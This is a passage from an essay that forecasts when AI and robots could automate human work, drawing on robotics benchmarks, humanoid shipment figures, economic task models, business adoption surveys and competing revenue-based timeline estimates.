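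These agents can recover from some mistakes. Averaged across the 12 benchmarks combined in *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), agents succeeded 86% of the time when no action failed, 72% when one or two did, and 49% when three or more did. The drop is partly due to task difficulty, since harder tasks also produce more failed actions. More than half of the successful attempts included at least one failed action, which is further evidence that errors don't simply compound.

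A robot that replaces a worker also has to keep working all day. In *PhAIL*, the operator had to trigger a safety stop in about one in 24 runs with the two fastest models, and in nearly one in five with the worst. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes a better test of endurance, in which a robot repeats its task for an hour while researchers count how often it needs help. If each robot needed help once an hour, one person could look after several, but the employer would still need that person.

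### Price and output

Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. The research firm IDC put 2025 shipments at about 18,000 and revenue at about $440 million, or about $24,000 per robot (reported by CGTN, 2026). Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* forecasts that advanced models will cost $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, and small ones with few abilities $8,000 to $10,000.

A $25,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for three years costs about $4 an hour, before power, repairs and supervision. If it works at a seventh of a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs about $29. Speed and reliability therefore matter more than the purchase price. A robot that could work three shifts a day at human speed would undercut nearly any wage in a rich country.

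Shipments of humanoid robots are growing very quickly from a low base. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its later figures, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), bring the total for the first nine months of 2026 above 38,000.

Few of these robots do ordinary jobs. More than 60% of the first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. In December, Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another firm's finding that "industrial and commercial" uses made up over 70%, but that category presumably includes commercial entertainment, such as dancing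 robots rented by theme parks. Counterpoint had earlier forecast, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72% of installations in 2027, far above their share of the first-half shipments.

Conventional industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counts five million in operation and more than 600,000 installed in 2025. Most repeat a few movements in a workspace that engineers have arranged around them.

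### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars show how long a technology can take to get from a convincing demonstration to ordinary use. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google self-driving car. Over the next few years, companies made very confident promises.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels by 2021 | The company it backed, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
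| John Zimmer (Lyft), September 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless within five years | Almost none were in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Public service from 2022; GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
| Elon Musk (Tesla), April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025 |

Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened the first driverless taxi service for the general public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. At the end of 2025 it had about 2,500 cars, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The public service opened five years after Mahan's ride, and ten years after the ride the fleet was less than a fifth the size of New York's yellow cab fleet.

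Growth has been much faster since the technology started working. As recently as May 2025, Waymo's fleet had about 1,500 cars. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* covers one of LEAP's first questions, about the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. LEAP's experts expected the share to rise from 0.27% in late 2024 to about 20% by the end of 2030, which would require it to double every year. The public expected 12%.

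Robots could take less time to develop than self-driving cars did. A robot that drops a towel harms nobody, so companies can put imperfect robots to work and learn from their mistakes. Robot developers also have far more capable AI models than self-driving car developers had in 2015. But driving is one job, on roads with published rules, and a general-purpose robot would have to learn thousands of jobs. In some of them, such as lifting a frail patient, mistakes can be as dangerous as they are in driving.

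### Two projections to 2050

Optimists expect robots to improve as language models did, once developers have enough training data. Companies already buy humanoid robots to collect this data, and robots deployed in workplaces will record more. AI could also design better robot hands and more realistic simulators for robots to practise in. If the best models doubled their speed each year, they would close the sevenfold speed gap in *PhAIL* in less than three years.

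The variety of tasks may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Thirteen hours of demonstrations for each of the 19,000 O\*NET tasks that Schaal scored would come to about 250,000 hours, only two and a half times what Xiaomi has already used. But most of those tasks are far broader than emptying a bin, and thirteen hours was enough only for slow and unreliable work.

Pessimists expect the last few percentage points of reliability to take up most of the development time, as they did with self-driving cars. Manufacturers then have to build the robots, and regulators have to approve them for use near children, patients and traffic. Even very clever AI can't speed up approval much if the evidence has to come from months of real use.

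A simple sum shows how much manufacturing matters. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If two-thirds of them do work that needs a body, and one robot can cover three shifts, replacing them all would take 800 million robots. If each lasts five years, factories would have to make 160 million a year just to replace the ones that wear out. Taking 200 million a year as the target,

years needed = log(200 million / present output) / log(yearly growth factor).

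IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95% a year to 2030. Another firm, Omdia, expects shipments to rise from 13,000 in 2025 to 2.6 million in 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026). That is growth of 70% a year. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports that installations of industrial robots took about ten years to double. That is growth of only 7% a year. The table extends each rate far beyond the period it came from.

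| Starting output | Yearly growth | Output reaches 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 humanoids in 2026 | 95% | 2039 |
| 50,000 humanoids in 2026 | 70% | 2042 |
| 50,000 humanoids in 2026 | 41% | 2050 |
| 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 | 7% | 2111 |

Growth of 41% a year for 24 years would be extraordinary, but solar power has come close. Yearly installations of solar panels rose from about 0.3 gigawatts in 2000 to about 600 in 2024, or 37% a year. However, solar panels were already a working product in 2000, and humanoids are not yet a working product for most jobs. If the robots sold over the next ten years are mainly for shows and research, and production of useful ones starts at 50,000 a year in 2036, output would have to grow by 81% a year to reach 200 million a year by 2050.

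This calculation is about whether machines will actually replace everyone who does physical work, whereas FAOL requires only that such machines could be built. If reliable robots arrive in the early 2040s, FAOL could therefore happen before 2050 while people continue to do most physical jobs for years afterwards.

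## Economic models of the tasks left to people

Machines may be able to do most work long before they can do all of it, and economists have modeled the period in between. In a task model, firms produce output by combining many tasks, each done by people or machines. A firm gives a task to machines once they can do it more cheaply than people. The model's predictions depend mostly on how well doing more of one task can make up for doing too little of another.

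### What happens when 90% of work time becomes free

In the most rigid case, every unit of output requires the tasks in fixed proportions. If machines take over tasks that filled 90% of a worker's time, she can spend all her time on the other 10%. She then does ten times as much of it, so her output rises at most tenfold. In general,

greatest gain = 1 / (1 − share of work time freed).

Freeing 90% of a worker's time raises her output at most tenfold, and freeing 99% raises it at most a hundredfold, so going from 90% to 99% can multiply output by ten again. This assumes that people who lose their old tasks can do the remaining ones. An accountant can't immediately start rewiring houses, and if she never learns to, the gain is smaller.

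Most production is less rigid than this. Economists usually represent it with a constant-elasticity formula,

Y = (a₁X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + aₙXₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is output, X₁ to Xₙ are the amounts of each task, and a₁ to aₙ are weights for their importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between tasks. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, they use about σ% more of it relative to the other. A σ of 0 means fixed proportions. As long as σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even if machines supply unlimited amounts of all the tasks but one. Above 1, firms can manage without some tasks altogether.

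Suppose people do all the tasks at first, and the tasks are equally important. If machines then do a share f of them in unlimited quantities, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks machines do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 320 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

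Economists disagree about which column to use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that models of AI-driven growth usually use a σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how firms have substituted between capital and labour in the past. The best-known recent sceptical model uses 0.3. Nobody has measured σ for an economy where machines do nearly everything.

### Growth limited by weak links

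In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones start from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services take up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The human share of tasks falls towards zero, but growth settles at 2% a year and workers still receive about two-thirds of GDP.

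In Aghion and colleagues' model, growth keeps accelerating if machines do every task. If machines also do all the research, output can become infinite within a finite time, at which point the model no longer describes a real economy. Aghion and colleagues suggest this might not happen because new ideas may get harder to find and natural laws limit some processes. For example, computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly. These limits could slow growth without preventing automation. Even an inefficient power station can run without staff, so an economy could grow slowly while machines did all the work.

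Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much such "weak links" matter. They had ChatGPT list tasks and judge when each was automated, a step they call "heroic". By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%, so workers still earned 58% of income from about a fifth of the tasks.

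They then imagine AI doing all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%. This result assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same, so the displaced workers produce nothing. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, which is still modest for infinite productivity.

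Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with AI speeding up research as well as production. If machines improve as they have in private business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless only people can do some essential tasks.

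In the slower simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether 3% of tasks stay human for ever or machines eventually do everything. We might therefore learn very little from growth figures between now and 2050 about whether full automation is possible.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicts even less, but over a shorter period. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. He took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and expected firms to find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14%, productivity rises by

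0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%

over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose different inputs for a similar calculation and got 0.7 points a year.

Acemoglu's estimate, which is often quoted against forecasts of human-level AI, is based on the assumption that AI will affect few tasks. If AI could do half of all tasks by 2035, his method would give a much larger gain. His estimate also covers only ten years, so it provides little evidence about the 2040s.

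### Growth when machines can do everything

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and assume machines can do more complex ones as technology improves. In their model, if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If there is no limit, and enough tasks are sufficiently complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. Wages can also fall before full automation if machines displace people faster than firms accumulate the capital those people would need to work elsewhere.

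Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. They give three reasons why it might: AI workers could produce more ideas, their numbers could grow much faster than the human population, and rapid automation could produce a large one-off gain within a few years.

For the second reason they work out a condition. If an AI worker is as productive as an average American and costs c dollars to build, growth exceeds 30% a year when

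c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They put c at about $15,000, from chip prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power, so saving 20% of output would be enough. If an AI worker cost five times as much, people would have to save about 62%. The low figure also assumes software as efficient as the brain and says nothing about robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation a serious obstacle and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

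Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines compute forecasts with a task model. Investment buys chips and research, the resulting compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Even with cautious settings, the simulated world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The model can't show whether full automation is possible, because it assumes that AI can eventually do every task. It also assumes that AI can replace workers without robots.

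GATE's default σ is about 0.6. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do 50% to 70%. When they add investor uncertainty, benefits that developers can't capture, and workers who never move to new tasks, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. But GATE's default settings also predict 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The same settings put the optimal global investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion. Investors put in far less, so the model is probably missing something important.

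Automating 30% of tasks can raise growth substantially even if the other 70% are bottlenecks. Under the formula behind the earlier table, with σ at 0.6, unlimited automation of 30% of tasks multiplies output by 2.4. Spread over five years, that is growth of about 20% a year, but over 25 years it is less than 4%. Lowering σ to 0.3, which strengthens the bottlenecks, reduces the five-year figure to about 11%. The speed of automation therefore matters even more than the strength of the bottlenecks.

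Two commentaries on Jones and Tonetti's model differ in emphasis. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links, while *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) stresses timing. The latter expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because it expects automation to come earlier.

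### Whether high wages remove the bottlenecks

Bottlenecks make the remaining human work valuable, which gives firms a reason to automate it. Suppose a carer earns $150 for looking after a patient with dementia overnight, and a robot could do it equally well for $300, so the care home employs the carer. If automation elsewhere makes the country richer and her pay triples to $450, the robot becomes cheaper without any technical improvement. In Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case, wages eventually rise enough to make machines cheaper than people on every task.

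Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the potential reward for automating their work is large. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a related mechanism, in which machines improve at a task by collecting data from doing it. When no task can easily stand in for another, the lagging tasks slow growth but also help bring about full automation, because machines in the model keep improving at those tasks and eventually do everything. Automation is more likely to stall when tasks are good substitutes, because investors can then put all their money into the few that machines already do well.

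But wages for the remaining work may not rise. If millions of displaced office workers retrain as carers, a carer's pay could fall to $100, and the care home would have no reason to buy even a $150 robot. Falling wages would also postpone HLMI and FAOL, even if the machines worked perfectly, because the survey definitions of both require machines to be cheaper than people.

A strong incentive also doesn't guarantee an invention. Hairdressers' pay in rich countries has risen many times over since 1900, but nobody sells a machine that cuts hair as well as they do. The incentive had little effect while robots couldn't see or handle hair. It will have much more effect once a crude version works, because a company can then estimate what a better one would cost.

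*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out when physical bottlenecks would keep people employed. If the supply of computing power has a ceiling, people can keep their work when an essential physical task would take a very large but finite amount of computing power to automate. If computing power grows without limit, they keep their work only if at least one such task would take an infinite amount.

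The second condition seems very unlikely to hold for work where only the result matters. People do every such task with a finite brain and a modest supply of food, so no law of nature makes it infinitely expensive. The first condition is much easier to meet before 2050. A robot that can rewire an old house may be possible in principle but still cost too much for decades.

Some economists expect people to move to tasks that don't exist yet, as they have after earlier waves of automation. This has worked well for two centuries, but only because machines couldn't do the new tasks. If AI can learn any task as cheaply as a person can, inventing new tasks doesn't create work that only people can do.

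I think bottlenecks like these are probably temporary, but they could last five years or sixty. None of these models predicts when they will end without an assumption about how fast machines will improve at the hardest tasks.

### Work reserved for people

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades. They include getting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. These tasks are hard to automate for different reasons. A robot that could rewire a building well enough would take over that job, because customers care about whether the lights work, not who did the wiring. In sport, the audience wants to watch people. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet people still follow the human world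 championship.

The law can also reserve work for people. A machine might weigh evidence and write a judgment better than a judge, but it would have no authority to send anyone to prison unless legislators granted it. The work of members of parliament also depends on legal authority. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's model, mentions rules protecting lawyers and judges as a possible bottleneck that the model leaves out.

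None of this should count against HLMI or FAOL, since both questions exclude intrinsically human advantages and concern feasibility, not adoption. For a judge, the test is whether a machine could do the legal reasoning better and more cheaply than a person.

Some respondents may have counted reserved jobs anyway, and anyone thinking of priests or prime ministers might have given FAOL a very late date. To estimate the effect, suppose that some respondents gave FAOL no chance for this reason, while everyone else gave it the same chance as HLMI. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave HLMI slightly more than a 50% chance by 2050 and FAOL slightly less than 20%, so about 60% of them would need to have made this mistake. By about 2110 the chances were roughly 80% and 50%, which requires only about 40%. The same share of mistaken respondents can't explain both dates, and both shares seem too high.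 Reserved jobs may explain some of the delay in FAOL, but probably not most of it.

Jobs that people want humans to do matter much more to the question of whether every occupation will in fact disappear. If even one country still has human judges in 2050, not every occupation will have disappeared. There could also be many such jobs. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their income on teachers, carers and performers whom they want to be human, just as they shifted their spending from food to services when farming became more productive.

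It is hard to predict how much people will pay to have a human do the work, because preferences and laws change. Lift passengers got used to pressing the buttons themselves, and several American states have changed their rules to allow cars without drivers. A parent who insists on a human teacher today might feel differently if a machine taught better, cost a tenth as much and had already taught the neighbours' children for years.

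## Adoption, revenue and jobs so far

Firms have been buying generative AI for about four years, so researchers can measure some of its effects on work. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast and the number of firms using AI keeps rising, but few jobs have visibly disappeared. People who expect human-level AI within a few years and those who expect it in a few decades both find support in these results.

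### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks up to 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey for the second half of October 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Older Census figures for AI use are much lower, partly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in "any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Under the old wording, the rate had risen by 3.9 points in a year, or 68%, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), which implies a rate just under 10%. Within months of the change, the rate under the new wording was about 18%.

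In October 2026, following an executive order, the Census Bureau changed the question again and now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The rate barely moved, so firms seem to have understood what the bureau meant.

Other sources give far higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents an index from Ramp, which handles other firms' spending. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of people who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses.

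| Survey | What counts as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census, October 2026 | Any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product or service | More than half |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter of 2025–26 | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs alumni, August 2026 | The owner reports using AI | 86% |
| McKinsey, May and June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |

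Much of the difference comes from who answers the surveys. Most American firms are tiny, and the Census rate gives every firm equal weight regardless of size. Willison calculates that AI use averaged 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees over the six surveys to early October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that when 18% of firms used AI, those firms employed 32% of workers.

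Firms also count as AI users even if they use it very little. One that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. In the same study, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

The Census rate rose by nearly eight points in the twelve months after the end of 2025, when adoption had seemed to stall. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* had cited a tracker in which daily use of generative AI at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% of working-age adults in a year. Firms predicted the Census increase better than commentators did. TechInformed describes a government working paper in which just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

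### Profits and productivity

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The 37% figure hadn't changed in a year, although more firms were using AI widely. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant.

Two other surveys used different standards. Deloitte found that 28% of businesses reported higher revenue from AI, up from 20% earlier in 2026 (TechRadar's *'The progress is real'*, 2026). Gartner surveyed 2,002 technology executives, and 13% said AI had added significant value (NDTV's *Just 13% Of Companies Getting Real Return On Investment From AI*). These percentages all reflect respondents' opinions, and few firms can work out what their profits would have been without AI.

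The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported even less. About nine in ten saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%, as @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports. That is about 0.1% a year, too small to notice in national productivity statistics. They expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, although 60% expected none.

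The personal gains may be partly imaginary. In METR's trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Real gains can also fail to raise a firm's profit. For example, an analyst who finishes a report two hours early adds nothing to profit if her manager still reads it on Friday.

### Jobs

Employers report few job losses from AI so far, and fewer than they predicted. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. About half that share now report that it did, but 39% expect it to in the coming year. Of the Goldman Sachs alumni who use AI, 84% reported no change in staff, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

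The effects may be larger for people starting out. In an August 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a bad year at a software company can't explain the gap by itself. But a company that hired too many people during the pandemic might stop recruiting junior programmers first, regardless of AI.

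Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a different result in Denmark in 2025. They linked a survey of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect of AI on pay or hours. Both studies could be right, because a firm that stops hiring graduates hurts people who never get a job there without changing its existing staff's pay or hours.

### What small effects can tell a forecaster

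Suppose AI now does 0.5% of the work people used to be paid for. If that share doubles every year, it will reach 64% in 2033. If it doubles every three years, it will reach 64% in 2047. In 2028 the two paths would still be only about one percentage point apart, a difference that would be hard to detect in employment statistics because people change jobs for so many other reasons.

The small amount of job displacement so far is therefore only weak evidence against early automation. Someone who expects AI to automate most office work by 2033 might have put the chance of seeing little displacement by now at 80%, and someone who expects it after 2045 might have put it at 95%. A forecaster who initially gave each view a 50% chance should now give the earlier date about 46%. The lack of displacement is much stronger evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment by 2026.

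### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they compare AI to the industrial revolution. They mean that it will affect the economy in the way earlier general technologies did, through a series of stages:

- developers improve the underlying methods, such as language models;
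- companies build products from them, such as coding agents;
- early users work out what the products are good for;
- organisations adapt, changing their jobs, structures and rules.

The last stage, adaptation, is the slowest. Narayanan restated the argument in a 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). When factory owners first switched to electric power, they put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came after they realised they could put motors wherever they needed power and rearranged the whole factory around the flow of work. This took about 40 years, and firms also had to change how they trained and hired people. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI will take decades too, and has hardly begun even in software.

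He gives two reasons why capable AI has replaced so few people. One is that agents are unreliable. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. His team measured models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

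The other is that the automated part of a job is often not the slow part. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code was a third of the work and the rest takes as long as before, writing code 45 times faster raises total output by only 48%.

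Narayanan also points to past cases in which automation increased demand. He says machine translation was close to human quality almost a decade ago, and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. But American banks have cut teller jobs since about 2010, as customers moved to online banking and stopped needing branches.

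The electricity comparison is the strongest part of the argument, but it may mislead because AI could help with the reorganisation in a way that electric motors couldn't. AI good enough to replace an engineer could probably also help to plan the changes, connect itself to a firm's old systems and train the staff. New firms could also start without any old structure to dismantle. Narayanan accepts that a "discontinuity" such as self-improving AI could break the pattern, but he doubts that any laboratory result would put everybody out of work, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, clinical trials of a new drug often take 10 to 15 years.

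His timetable is also closer to the optimists' than its reputation suggests. He expects firms to have fundamentally reorganised work before 2050, "a couple of decades from now". He expects people to remain in charge of the machines, much as an operator controls a crane, but this is partly a recommendation. He argues that it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to own companies and hire people, and that governments should prevent it. A reader can agree with that and still think machines will be able to do the work.

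### How long use lags behind ability

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that to about 10 years because AI has spread faster so far, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage. The Census data fit this fairly well, though using AI is a much smaller step than letting it do half the jobs. The odds that an American firm uses AI rose by a factor of about 1.6 over the past year. If they keep rising at that rate, 90% of firms will use it by about the end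 of 2033, eleven years after ChatGPT came out.

Alexander attributes almost all the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation, though he notes that regulation has delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five. His median date for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, and adding his median gap puts its actual use in half of those jobs at around 2044. (Adding medians isn't exact, but it is close enough here.) The other half of knowledge work and nearly all physical work would still not be automated.

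### Erdil's twenty years and Greenblatt's four

Revenue is a better measure of how much work AI is doing than the number of users, because firms rarely keep paying large sums for something useless. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) used revenue to argue for a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. He wrote this in April, around the time he left Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

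Erdil first estimated what all remote work is worth. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this up to $30 trillion for the world, then lowered it to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He then estimated that Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent average rate.

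He thought growth would slow down. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but adjusted for inflation it has doubled at most twice since. Nvidia's sales had been rising by a roughly constant amount each quarter, so their percentage growth was falling. The table shows how much a slowdown matters, assuming that revenue has to double seven times from about $160 billion and that the first doubling takes a year.

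| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 30% (Erdil's assumption) | 26 |
| 50% (a constant amount each year) | 127 |

A separate calculation based on computing power also gave about 20 years. Erdil expected AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. If chips keep improving and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, AI would have about ten times the combined computing power of all human brains by 2045.

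A software-only feedback loop could make all this irrelevant, but Erdil thought there was only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold in the next decade without much more compute. He thought that a researcher's job was nearly as hard to automate as remote work in general. He also expected AI researchers to run short of chips for experiments, partly because many of the best new methods work only at large scale. He called these arguments "not very strong".

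Greenblatt replied that the obvious revenue trend pointed to about four years. AI companies' revenue was then about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. He assumed that they would keep only a tenth of the value they created, so $2 trillion of revenue would be enough. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would take 4.2 years to grow that hundredfold. Greenblatt has a low opinion of the method too, and gave only about a 30% chance that growth would stay that fast until revenue reached $2 trillion.

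Revenue has since grown faster than Greenblatt assumed. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, five times his starting figure from 15 months earlier. That is equivalent to 3.6-fold growth a year.

| Growth from July 2026 | Revenue reaches $2 trillion | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 2028 | 2030 |
| 3-fold a year | 2029 | 2031 |
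| 2-fold a year | 2030 | 2034 |
| 3-fold at first, with Erdil's slowdown | About 2032 | Late 2040s |

The choice of threshold hardly matters if growth is steady, but it shifts the date by over 15 years under Erdil's slowdown. Nobody knows what share of the value AI companies will keep. If competition drives prices down, they could earn much less than $2 trillion even when AI does all remote work. The extra revenue so far supports Greenblatt's view, but it doesn't show whether growth will slow once revenue reaches ten or twenty times its present level.

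Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed somewhat. Revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second (Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026)) and about $17 billion in the third (ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026)). Quarterly growth therefore fell from 145% to 47%, which would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Some of this revenue doesn't pay for automated work. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI developers training on Claude's answers.

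Another of Erdil's observations has proved more accurate. In 2025 AI revenue was only about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent chip in the world, roughly what the average person produces, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise. If OpenAI and Anthropic still used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute in July 2026, they were earning about $16,000 to $21,000 a year per chip. Revenue per chip was therefore higher, but most of the growth in revenue came from running more chips.

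In April 2025, Erdil gave a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years. His median was 20 years, or around 2045, and I know of no later estimate by him. Even by this prominent case for long timelines, remote work is more likely than not to be fully automated by 2050.

### What happened to radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His forecast was about AI's ability, and his advice assumed that AI would then replace radiologists. Narayanan, like many others, remembers him predicting that the profession would be practically extinct in five years.

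Hinton was too early about AI's ability, but not absurdly so. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working in the usual way, and had 44% fewer readings to do. For one type of scan, this is close to what Hinton predicted, except that a radiologist was still involved. Much of the software on sale looks for one condition in one kind of image, so a hospital would need many programs to cover what a single radiologist notices.

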